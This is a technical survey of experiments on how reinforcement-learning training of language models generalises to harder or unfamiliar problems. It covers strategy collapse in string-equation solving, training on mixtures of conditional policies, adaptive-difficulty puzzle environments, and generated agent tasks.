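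Zhong and colleagues compared training methods on altered problems by changing details in OpenToM stories, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer was reversed. With reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 89.1% on the original stories to 81.2% on the altered ones. With SFT on answers alone, it fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. Altering a fact in a story is a milder test than altering the rules of arithmetic, but the result shows that a model trained by reinforcement learning can respond to what a problem states. All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't establish how reliably the strongest models of late 2026 handle altered questions.

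### The same training score, different behaviour elsewhere

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose success in training did not predict its behaviour elsewhere at all. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. The questions under the two labels were identical.

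They then used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model played each character about half the time. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model then played Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. When they trained it on B questions instead, the model played Bob and refused every A question.

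Before this training, the original Gemma model scored 65% on the same kind of question. Its score on label A is therefore almost the same as the final Alice model's, although it had not been trained to refuse questions labelled B.

Two models that solve the training problems equally well get the same reward, even if one uses a sound method and the other uses a trick that would fail on any other kind of problem. Training on more problems of the same kind doesn't help, because both models give the same answers to those too.

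Barzdukas and colleagues support this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a model behaves according to policy i (a way of responding, such as Alice's) with probability wᵢ. If training can change only these probabilities, each policy's underlying score changes at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R),

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training problems and R is the average for the whole mixture. Behaviour on other problems does not appear in the formula. They prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that were more common at the start pull further ahead of the others.

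Training can separate two policies only if it includes problems on which they behave differently. Training on a wider range of problems can still fail if it includes none of these. In a larger version of the experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F raised accuracy to about 60% on those three and reduced it to zero on B, C and E.

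In another version, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 fixed the model's answers for that year, and further training fixed those for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. This resembles the repeated patching that worried Sun and colleagues in the OMEGA experiments.

The design of the experiments partly caused these failures, because no character answered under every label. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the experiments as an "existence proof" and do not claim that ordinary models contain an Alice and a Bob. The two-character result held for three other models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so it does not depend on the model being tiny. In an ordinary model, a general way of answering may start out far more common than any narrow one that earns the same reward. If so,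 their proof implies that training would favour the general one.

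## A sound method abandoned on harder problems: the string-equation experiment

Pang and Wang's model learned a sound method and used it on most familiar problems, but it often went back to guessing on harder problems of the same form. They call this reasoning-strategy collapse. It differs from relying on a shortcut, where the model never learned the skill it appears to have. Adding a different kind of problem to the training data largely prevented the collapse, while adding more functions of the original kind did not. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses "strategy collapse" differently, to mean that one method crowds out the others during training and accuracy then drops sharply.

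### Finding several inputs for one output

Yuan and colleagues, whose string functions inspired this experiment, asked their model to work out a function's output. Pang and Wang reversed the task by giving the model the Python code of a function f and an output y. The model has to find several different strings of digits x for which f(x) = y, which resembles solving an equation or tracing a bug back to its cause.

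One of the functions replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, pairing the last digit with the first. Suppose the output y is 22. A solver using derivation calls the input digits a and b. Both output digits equal |a − b|, so the only condition is |a − b| = 2, which immediately gives solutions such as 20, 31 and 42. A solver using enumeration checks whole strings one by one, finding that 00 gives 00, 01 gives 11, 02 gives 22, and so on.

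Either method works here because 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are solutions. Longer solutions are much harder to guess. For y = 2222, 40 of the 10,000 four-digit strings work, and for y = 222222, only 112 of 1,000,000 do. Deriving a solution barely gets harder, because each digit must still differ by 2 from its neighbours, so 5757 and 575757 are solutions.

Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions for which several inputs can give the same output. They used 18 in training and kept 6 for testing. The training set had 50,000 equations with outputs of 4 to 6 digits, each asking for two solutions. The in-distribution test had equations of the same size, built from the 6 held-out functions. Four harder tests of 1,024 equations each changed something more:

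- More answers: the model must find 3 to 6 solutions.
- Longer outputs: y has 6 to 10 digits.
- Longer outputs and more answers: both changes at once.
- Length change: six new functions give an output one digit longer or shorter than the input.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and discarded groups of answers whose rewards were all identical. The reward depended mainly on how many of the requested solutions were correct and distinct. Training lasted 200 steps of 16 equations, so the model learned from only about 3,200 of the 50,000 equations. A shortage of similar problems therefore did not limit its performance.

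### From derivation to guessing

After this training, the model scored just over 90% on the in-distribution test and used derivation in 85% of its answers. It still scored above 80% when it had to find more solutions. On the other three tests, it used derivation in fewer than half of its answers. On the length-changing functions, the largest shift, its accuracy was 6%. In most of its failures, the model kept listing candidate strings until it ran out of tokens.

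Pang and Wang argue that this is neither a lack of ability, since the model had learned to derive solutions, nor reward hacking, since its learned method was sound. However, the in-distribution test is a fairly undemanding check of what the model had learned, because they deliberately chose easier functions that shared many building blocks with the training functions.

Pang and Wang's way of classifying answers may also exaggerate the change of method. They had another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, label each answer, and it agreed with their own labels on 96 of 100 samples. They instructed it to put answers that mostly repeat themselves in a separate class, even if those answers began with a valid derivation, and then counted that class as enumeration. Some of the apparent switch to guessing may therefore be derivations that got stuck, and they do not report how many.

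Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer would use derivation or enumeration. Its predictions beat a strict baseline even when it used activations from before the model had written any reasoning. They suggest that the model comes to a harder problem with a method already selected. But by that point the model has read the whole equation, so the classifier may be detecting features of the equation that make a derivation likely to fail.

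### Adding equations with one solution

The remedy was to mix in equations with exactly one solution. For these, Pang and Wang wrote bijective functions, in which every output comes from exactly one input. One of them reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. For y = 352, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 241, and reversing that gives the solution, 142.

They trained a second copy of the model on equal numbers of single-solution and multiple-solution equations. This "mixed" model did about as well on the in-distribution test as the first, "single-kind" model. On the harder tests, it used derivation far more often and was more accurate. They repeated both runs twice with different random seeds and training samples. The table gives the results on the length-changing functions.

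| Run | Accuracy, single-kind | Accuracy, mixed | Derivation, single-kind | Derivation, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| First repeat | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Second repeat | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The gap is much larger than the variation between runs. The mixed model also had less practice at finding several solutions, which the test requires. It trained for the same number of steps, but only about half of its equations required several solutions.

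The change of method explains only part of the gain in accuracy. Even if all of the single-kind model's correct answers in the main run came from derivation, its derivations succeeded only about 12.5% of the time (6.0/48.0). At that rate, the mixed model, which used derivation in 91.6% of its answers, would have had an accuracy of about 11%. It reached 25.2%, so it seems to have become better at carrying out derivations as well as more likely to attempt them.

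Pang and Wang also tried mixtures with a quarter and three quarters single-solution equations. The larger the share of these equations, the more often the model used derivation, but the model trained on the equal mixture was the most accurate. To find out why, they examined 128 test equations on which the three models' results differed. The model trained on the most single-solution equations made mistakes carrying out its method on 32.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mixture model. It gave fewer solutions than required on 11.7%.

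In one of these equations, the function adds up the input's digits one at a time and, after each digit, outputs the last digit of the total's square. The target was 119641. The model set up the right conditions and worked through the first few totals, but stopped applying the method halfway through. It wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly" and gave 102864, which produces 119191. A correct answer is 102189.

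### A small gain in mathematics

Pang and Wang also tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks without further training. The untrained model averaged 35.1%, the single-kind model 35.9% and the mixed model 39.8%.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Single-kind | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| Minerva-Math | 36.0% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6% | 38.1% | 39.9% |
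| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The average gives every benchmark equal weight, although the last three have only 40, 30 and 30 problems. Those three benchmarks account for almost nine-tenths of the mixed model's lead over the single-kind model, but the lead on them amounts to only seven problems. The scores are therefore weak evidence that better habits carried over to mathematics.

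One AIME problem was to find the number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The mixed model reduced this to b + 7 dividing 56, checked every divisor of 56 and found both bases, 21 and 49. The single-kind model rearranged the condition differently, wrongly narrowed the search to the divisors of 7, and missed 21. But on MATH-500, the single-kind model was more reliable at long routine calculations. For example, it completed a polynomial division that the mixed model set up correctly but didn't finish.

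### Counting bits

Pang and Wang explain the effect by how much each step of reasoning narrows the search. Let Y be the set of possible answers and Y* the set of correct ones. The information needed to find a correct answer is

D = log(|Y| / |Y*|).

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives D in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. A six-digit equation with one solution has a million candidates, so D = log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. With 112 solutions, as for y = 222222 above, D is about 13 bits.

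If a solver takes T steps and chooses among b options at each, it gains at most log b bits per step. It therefore needs

T log b ≥ D.

Working out one digit from an equation narrows ten options to one and so supplies 3.3 bits, which means six such steps can supply the 20 bits. Ruling out one wrong string among a million supplies about 0.0000014 bits. Enumeration can succeed on a small problem, but as problems grow, the number of guesses it needs soon exceeds any token limit.

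Pang and Wang prove that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the ideal credit for each token is how much it changes the model's chance of eventually being right. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but they show that with large groups it pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as the ideal credit would. A step that eliminates many candidates usually raises the chance of success more than a single failed guess does, so it should get more credit.

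These proofs hold for any problem with a right-or-wrong reward, so they do not show why single-solution equations should favour derivation. The credits in an answer always add up to its reward minus the model's chance of success at the start, so a lucky guess and a correct derivation on the same equation earn the same total. Derivation becomes more common only if it succeeds more often than guessing.

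The number of solutions could matter here. Suppose each guess takes 50 tokens, an invented but plausible figure. The limit of 8,192 tokens then allows about 160 guesses. For y = 2222, with 40 solutions among 10,000 strings, 160 random guesses have a 47% chance of finding at least one solution. If there is only one solution, the chance is less than 2%. Training therefore often rewards guessing on equations with many solutions, but almost never on equations with only one.

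Two further training runs test the account without using single-solution equations. In one, Pang and Wang cut the limit on each answer from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, which leaves less room for guessing. In the other, they added conditions to each equation, such as a first digit that cannot be 1, 3, 4 or 7, so fewer strings count as solutions. Both changes led the model to use derivation more often on the harder tests. This supports the account because the functions stayed the same and only guessing became less likely to succeed. But neither run matched the mixed model's overall accuracy, though each beat it on some tests.

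They also applied the idea to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. With ordinary training, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 24% and then fell below 10%. When half the puzzles had to be solved within two moves of the shortest solution, it reached about 30%. This comparison concerns the stability of training and doesn't test whether a model keeps using a method on unfamiliar problems.

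### How strong the controls are

The mixed model's training differed from the single-kind model's in more than the number of solutions. It included twice as many functions, and the new equations might have been harder. Pang and Wang checked both possible explanations and concluded that neither accounts for the gain.

To test the effect of diversity, the researchers trained another model on equations with several solutions, but added enough new functions to match the number in the mixed model's training. Accuracy did not improve, so having more functions was not enough. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because both models spread the same amount of practice over the same number of functions.

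The added functions were much like the old ones, though. One of the original functions averages each digit with its neighbour and rounds down, and one of the new ones does the same and then adds 1. Pang and Wang also found the new functions easier for the model, and they report no repeats of this run. The control shows that adding similar functions did not help, but it gives little evidence on whether a more varied set of equations with several solutions would. The single-solution equations also made the training data more diverse. The result is best read as evidence that the kind of problem added matters more than the number of functions.

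The evidence on difficulty is less direct. The mixed model's training score lagged at first, then caught up and finished slightly higher, which suggests that its problems were not harder throughout. Pang and Wang also note that a program can reverse a bijective function one digit at a time, while a function with several possible inputs for the same output can force the program to follow many branches. A run on harder equations of the original kind, such as ones with longer outputs, would be more direct evidence, but they don't report one.

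Pang and Wang's two further runs complicate the claim, since both made the training problems harder and both encouraged derivation. The results are consistent if what matters is how hard a problem is to solve by guessing. Pang and Wang acknowledge that pure enumeration is harder on single-solution equations. So although general difficulty may not explain the gain, the difficulty of guessing is central to their explanation.

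Another possible reason the mixed model's derivations succeeded more often is that practice with the single-solution functions taught operations that the hardest test needed. Those functions mostly rearrange digits and add fixed amounts, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The length-changing functions also involve additions that wrap round, although at 5 instead of 10. For example, one adds the first digit to the last and drops the last. One could check this explanation by training on the same single-solution functions but reducing each output digit to its remainder after division by 5, which would give every equation many solutions. If this training worked just as well, having a single solution would not be the cause of the improvement.

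Pang and Wang repeated the main comparison with a different set of multiple-solution functions in both training and testing. The mixed model again used derivation more consistently and did much better on the length-changing functions. Together with the repeated runs, this makes it fairly certain that adding single-solution equations helps this model, though the reason is less certain.

### When training favours the better method

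In one experiment on probability questions, training moved models towards a better method on harder problems. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models on questions about networks of ten yes-or-no variables. A brute-force solution uses one large sum over every combination of values for the variables that the question leaves open. With eight such variables, the sum has 256 terms. An incremental solution removes one or two variables at a time. After reinforcement learning, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models used the incremental method more often, with the largest shift on the hardest questions.

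The training data may explain why these results differ from those for the string equations. These models were trained on networks of the same size as those in the test, including questions on which large sums often go wrong, so the reward could favour the better method where the choice of method mattered most. The 3-billion-parameter model rarely succeeded with any step-by-step method before training, which may be why, after training, it usually stated an answer without calculating.

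How developers arrange varied data can matter too. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on two data sets of school-level word problems. In both, half of the solutions were in ordinary language and half in Python code, but the first data set gave only one type of solution for each problem, while the second gave both. As training continued, pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply with the first data set but stayed almost stable with the second. They argue that nothing in a problem shows why its solution uses code, so a model that sees only one type per problem learns to choose between them using irrelevant cues.

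They found signs of the same weakness in models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. These models could reason at length and check their work, but they mostly wrote short, direct answers when asked to do arithmetic in an unusual base, such as 6 + 3 in base 7. Making them begin with "Okay", which tended to trigger longer reasoning with more checking, improved their performance by up to 60%.

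Other work also suggests that some additions to the training data help more than others. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains agents on questions about fictional people. Training on longer chains of relationships, such as a friend of a parent of Alice, helped most on real-world questions overall, while practice at comparing people mainly helped with comparison questions. In *Gym-V* (2026), which trains models on visual tasks, practice on one game sometimes taught a default strategy that was wrong for another. *Forge* (2026) instead credits variety itself. A model trained on ten kinds of optimization task scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, while one trained on three kinds, with over three times as much data per task, scored 53.0. The difference is very small, but it suggests that spreading the data across more kinds of task did no harm.

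### From a 7-billion-parameter model to stronger ones

Pang and Wang demonstrate the collapse in one model, which they chose because the task suited its abilities. Of the two others they tried, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the in-distribution test after training, so its failures on harder equations would have been weak evidence about its choice of method. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 training steps, and they set it aside because it had so little left to learn. They do not report whether it kept using derivation on the harder tests. These equations would probably be easy for the best models of late 2026, so a comparable test of those models would need harder problems.

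*Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) found that stronger models, including ones that were advanced at the time, also sometimes searched exhaustively for the answer to a brainteaser that people had solved more cleverly. They did so more often when they could not accurately summarize the human solution, which suggests that they were sometimes incapable of the cleverer method.

Three more recent open models changed strategy more often as problems got harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted their strategy changes per 1,000 tokens of reasoning. From the lowest difficulty level to the highest, the rate rose from 1.16 to 1.81 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1.04 to 3.00 for GLM 5.1 and from 1.45 to 3.41 for Kimi K2.6. The count relies on keywords, so it doesn't show whether a model switched from guessing to derivation or the other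 way around.

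## Training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds of problem

Pang and Wang saw no improvement when they gave their model twice as many functions of a familiar kind, but adding a new kind of equation helped a good deal. Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training set-up, and tested them on 50 environments that none of the models had practised. All four models they tried did better when trained on more environments. This is the most direct comparison available between adding more problems and adding more kinds of problem, although it supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw.

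### Environments that get harder as the model improves

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, each with its own problem generator and checker. Many come from programming competitions, but the model has to work out the answer without running code. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In the integration environment, for example, the generator makes up a function and shows the model only its derivative. The checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with that derivative, so it never has to integrate.

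Every environment has a difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, a list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, or 3 at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20. A nearly correct answer earns partial credit, equal to the share of numbers in the right place raised to the tenth power. Swapping two numbers in a list of 20 therefore reduces the reward from 1 to 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

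The difficulty adapts to the model in four steps:

1. Training starts with level 0 problems only, and the model answers each problem 16 times.
2. The training program keeps a count of correct answers at the highest level in use.
3. Once it has at least 128 answers from that level, it works out the accuracy. If this is 90% or more, it adds the next level. It then restarts the count.
4. It draws new problems evenly from the levels in use, and drops the lowest level whenever there are more than four.

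A model that has reached level 10 in sorting trains on lists of about six to eight numbers and no longer trains on lists of three. At 90% accuracy, all 16 answers to a problem are correct only about 19% of the time (0.9^16), so most problems still provide a training signal when the level rises.

To test this rule, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting alone and on multiplication alone, with either adaptive or fixed difficulty. With difficulty fixed at levels 0 and 1, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, few problems were of a suitable difficulty. At level 100, for example, the sorting formula gives lists of about 41,000 numbers, but the model could write only 8,192 tokens. Adaptive difficulty did as well as or better than levels 0 to 20, which is the fairest comparison because the test used the same range. The adaptive method was not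 given that range at the start.

When the four models trained on 256 environments together, they all again did better with adaptive difficulty than with a fixed range of levels 0 to 20 in every environment. After 400 steps, the highest level in use under adaptive difficulty ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. A narrower fixed range might have come closer to matching adaptive difficulty, because the test problems came from levels 0 to 4 and much of the 0 to 20 range was far harder.

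### The nested collections

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments at random and generated 50 test problems from each, 2,500 in all. They chose 256 of the remaining environments for training and built three smaller collections, each contained in the next larger one. The last column of the table shows roughly how many problems each environment would supply in 400 training steps, at 128 problems a step.

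| Environments | What the collection contains | Problems per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication | 51,200 |
| 4 | Also division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm | 12,800 |
| 16 | Also 12 others, such as finding the shortest path through a network | 3,200 |
| 256 | Also 240 others, such as integrals, Minesweeper and packing a knapsack | 200 |

The runs started from four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had only been pretrained, and DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on R1's answers. The other two, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B-v2, had already been trained with reinforcement learning. For all four, training on more environments consistently raised accuracy on the held-out ones. Every run used adaptive difficulty, so differences in how they handled difficulty cannot explain the result.

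The multiplication environment can generate unlimited problems, but a model trained only on it did worse on unfamiliar environments than models trained on more kinds of problem. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should add environments, because more problems from the same one are not enough.

The experiment rules out the explanation that transfer was poor because the practice problems had become too easy to teach the model anything. In the multiplication run, the model still fell behind even though the problems kept getting harder as it improved.

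Although the supply of problems was unlimited, every collection got the same amount of training, so the experiment compares ways of dividing a fixed number of problems among environments. It does not show what ten times as much multiplication practice would do. That much multiplication seems unlikely to teach a model to find a path through a network, but testing this would require measuring accuracy as the practice increases.

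The result may also depend on the choice of multiplication as the single environment. Long multiplication follows the same procedure whatever the numbers are, so it provides very narrow practice. A logic puzzle might have taught more, because solving one involves trying possibilities, checking them and backing out of mistakes. In the fine-tuning experiment by Ren and colleagues, worked solutions to the arithmetic game Countdown alone raised scores in science and code. The next three environments in the chain are also close to arithmetic, so the larger collections differ from the smaller ones in subject as well as in number. Zeng and colleagues built only one chain of collections. Training on many single environments separately could have shown whether the best of them matched a mixed set of 16.

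Larger collections are also more likely to include an environment very similar to a test environment. One held-out environment is a version of Countdown, and another version is among the 256. One held-out task is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and one of the 256 training tasks is to count such trees. Neither of these training environments is in the three smaller collections. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on problems similar to the test rather than from a more general skill. Separate scores for held-out environments with and without a close match in the training set would help distinguish the two explanations.

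### A model that had stopped improving

Benchmarks written by other people are a harder test because their problems do not share the format of the training environments. Zeng and colleagues used six, which cover competition mathematics, code and logic and include 500 problems from OMEGA. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, which NVIDIA had trained for more than 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, until it stopped improving.

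Training on all 400 environments raised the model's average score by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 H100 hours. Continuing to train on its old data set of about 136,000 problems raised the average by 0.49 points in 3,600 H100 hours.

The comparison shows that fresh environments helped this model more than familiar data did. It doesn't show that a varied data set beats a homogeneous one, because the old data were already varied. They covered five areas, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, and one of these was Reasoning Gym. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, describe it as a library of over 100 generated tasks in subjects such as algebra, logic and games, also with adjustable difficulty. The model had therefore practised many kinds of generated puzzle before it reached its plateau.

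Other things changed along with the data. The new environments adapted to the model, and the model could write up to 24,576 tokens per answer while training on them. The comparison run appears to be one that *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes, which used 64 chips for 56.3 hours and had a limit of 16,384 tokens. So some of the gain may come from practice at longer reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also got past the plateau without new data by having the model answer each problem in the same five areas 512 times instead of 16. The table shows the model's scores on their own tests.

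| Further training | H100 hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 answers per problem | 8,560 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 answers per problem | 7,860 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 answers per problem | 11,120 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

They attribute the difference to how training affects correct answers that the model could have given but did not sample. An update makes the sampled correct answers more likely, and it can make the unsampled ones less likely as a side effect. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time will be missing from about 85% of groups of 16 samples, but from under 1% of groups of 512.

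When Liu and colleagues pooled more than 10,000 test results at equal amounts of computing, using 512 answers per problem gave an average advantage of only a third of a percentage point. This approach also took far more computing than the 1,100 hours that Zeng and colleagues used, though the two teams' tests differ too much to compare their scores directly. With 16 answers per problem, 41% of the samples still came from problems with both right and wrong answers when progress stalled. The model could therefore still learn from its old kinds of problem, and the plateau was partly a limit of the training method.

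### Generated puzzles against 103,000 mathematics problems

Zeng and colleagues ran another comparison starting from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions but not yet trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, using the same number of steps and the same settings for both.

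The copy trained on the environments finished about 2 points ahead on average. It led in code and logic, as expected, since the other copy was trained only on mathematics. More surprisingly, it also did better on OMEGA and OlympiadBench, and about as well on AIME. Four of the six benchmarks were mathematical, which should have favoured the copy trained on DeepMath-103K.

This is good evidence that puzzles can be useful practice for mathematics, but weaker evidence about the effect of variety. DeepMath-103K has fixed difficulty, so a model may find many of its problems too easy or too hard. Sorting the mathematics problems by difficulty and giving them to the model under the same 90% rule could separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty. Zeng and colleagues also call their approach far cheaper, because DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. They do not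 estimate the cost of writing their 400 environments by hand, which they describe as substantial work.

### Turning programming problems into 2,739 environments

In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automated most of that work. They started with 4,973 programming competition problems and had a language model, GLM-4.6, write a generator for each. The correct answers came from existing solutions to the original problems. They rejected an environment if several independent solutions gave different answers to a generated problem, or if problems of the same size produced too narrow a range of answers. This left 2,739 environments.

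Their difficulty rule can lower the level as well as raise it:

new level = old level + β × (accuracy − target accuracy),

where β sets how fast the level moves. If the result is 2.3 and the program needs ten problems, it takes seven from level 2 and three from level 3.

The model practises on only 64 environments at a time, with one problem from each per step. The program replaces an environment if its level has not risen over the last ten steps, or if the model has spent five steps in a row getting every answer wrong or working at the top level. A replaced environment can return later.

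Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on nested sets of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments, using the difficulty control throughout. Both models improved as the sets grew. If each run used 64 problems a step for 1,300 steps, as their main run did, each environment supplied about 10,400 problems in the smallest set and about 30 in the largest. The models therefore did better with a little practice in each of thousands of environments than with a lot of practice in each of eight, as in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues. The tests here were standard benchmarks, such as MATH-500 and AIME, so the gains are less likely to be explained by test problems that closely resemble the training environments.

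They then tested difficulty separately by keeping the environments but choosing the levels at random, and the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell. It also fell when they kept the difficulty control but drew problems at random from the whole pool instead of using the active set of 64. That run had access to as many environments as the full method and switched between them more freely. So variety over the whole of training seems to help most when the model stays with each environment long enough to make progress.

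The number of environments can overstate how many methods a model has to learn. One environment is based on a problem where the solver may flip the signs of some numbers at the start of a list and some at the end to make the total as large as possible. The generator that Xu and colleagues print as an example produces only positive numbers, so the best choice is to flip nothing and the answer is the sum of the list. If the training environment works the same way, the model only has to add the numbers, although the problem appears to require search. Neither of their checks would catch this, because every correct solution returns the same sum and different lists have different sums.

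Xu and colleagues report a higher average than training on DeepMath-103K gives in the same number of steps, but their run on the 4-billion-parameter model took about 960 H100 hours, against 490 for DeepMath-103K. Late in training, their model wrote an average of 5,427 tokens per answer, compared with 2,301 for the model trained on DeepMath-103K. As with the saturated model, longer reasoning may account for part of the higher average.

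### When six times as many environments added almost nothing

Adding environments does not always help this much. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on either 50 or 300 environments, with 6,400 problems in both cases. In other runs, they joined environments. For example, if one environment produces a list and another takes a list as input, a program can feed the first's output into the second. In some of the resulting problems, the model had to carry out the steps in order. In others, it was given the start and end points and had to work out the order of the steps. A third kind combined several unrelated problems in one prompt.

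The table shows average scores on benchmarks of code, mathematics, logic, instruction following and long documents. The untrained model scored 49.2.

| Training problems | 50 environments | 300 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Joined together | 50.8 | 51.9 |

Training on six times as many environments added 0.2 points when the problems were kept separate, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Training on joined problems from 50 environments did slightly better than training on separate problems from 300. In the string-function experiment, practice at combining skills also beat practice at single skills.

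Xiang and colleagues don't describe adjusting the difficulty during training, which may explain why the extra environments helped so little. The model's reward on the separate problems rose quickly, while its benchmark scores peaked early at about 50.5. The advantage of joined problems could come from their greater difficulty or their greater variety. Longer chains helped only up to a point, with average scores of 50.8 when chains were fixed at two steps, 51.2 at five and 50.7 at six. On the longest chains, the model earned lower rewards and had less difference between good and bad answers to learn from.

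The starting point of 50 may also matter. Zeng and colleagues saw improvement from a single environment upwards, and 50 environments may already teach most of the habits that a small model can learn from puzzles of this sort. But Xu and colleagues found further gains well beyond 50 environments when they controlled the difficulty, so there is no fixed number at which variety stops helping.

The same pattern appeared in two models of 14 billion parameters. Training on 300 separate environments raised their averages by 0.6 and 1.3 points, and joining the problems raised them by 3.1 and 2.3. These gains are modest. The strongest models of late 2026 have also had far more varied training than any model in these experiments. Adaptive difficulty should still help them, because they would quickly master any fixed set of easy puzzles. Their gain from the puzzles themselves is harder to predict. Zeng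 and colleagues compare their environments to teaching a pupil long multiplication when calculators exist, and a strong model can write and run a sorting program in seconds. None of these experiments measured whether practice at sorting without code still improves such a model's reasoning.

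## Training agents on many tools and tasks: evidence from large models

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search or a database, and reads each result before choosing its next step, often dozens of times in one task. Developers now train large models on thousands of simulated workplaces with different tools, and a few have published the effects of changing that mix. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and MiniMax-M2 has 230 billion, compared with 1.5 to 7 billion for most of the models discussed so far. Their developers' findings agree with the small-model experiments, but the best-controlled comparisons again come from models of about 8 billion parameters.

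### More attempts, more tasks or new rules

"More data" is even more ambiguous for agents than for puzzles. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three things that developers all call "environment scaling". Take a simulated online shop in which an agent can search for products and place orders. A developer could add:

- trajectories, which are records of complete attempts, such as more examples of agents ordering the same mug;
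- tasks, such as returning a mug to the same shop;
- rules, such as a shop where the agent must confirm each payment with a separate tool, or where a search shows only ten results.

They define an environment by its rules: which actions the agent can take, what those actions do, what the agent can see and what feedback it gets. A new goal or starting situation doesn't change these rules, so it counts only as a new task. Two environments count as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them, no matter how much their code differs.

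By this definition, Zeng and colleagues' hundreds of puzzle environments arguably add new tasks but not new rules, because in all of them the model reads a problem, writes an answer and gets a score. Zhang and colleagues argue that more trajectories and tasks mainly improve an agent under rules it already knows, and cannot replace practice under new ones. Their paper is a position paper, so evidence for this claim has to come from training runs.

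### How DeepSeek-AI generated its tasks

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, lists about 85,000 agent tasks for reinforcement learning.

| Kind of task | Number | Tools and data |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real |
| General | 4,417 | Synthetic |

An AI agent built the general tasks and their environments:

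1. It starts with a category, such as planning a trip, collects data from the internet and stores them in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools for that database, such as a function that lists all the hotels in a city.
3. It proposes a simple task, along with a program that solves it and another that checks the solution. The solving program may use the tools but may not read the database directly, so the task is solvable with the tools alone.
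4. It makes the task harder step by step, and adds tools if the existing ones no longer suffice.

DeepSeek-AI kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with an average of 2.4 tasks each. In one, the agent plans three days of travel from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan together and have ratings of at least 4.0. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a short program can check it.

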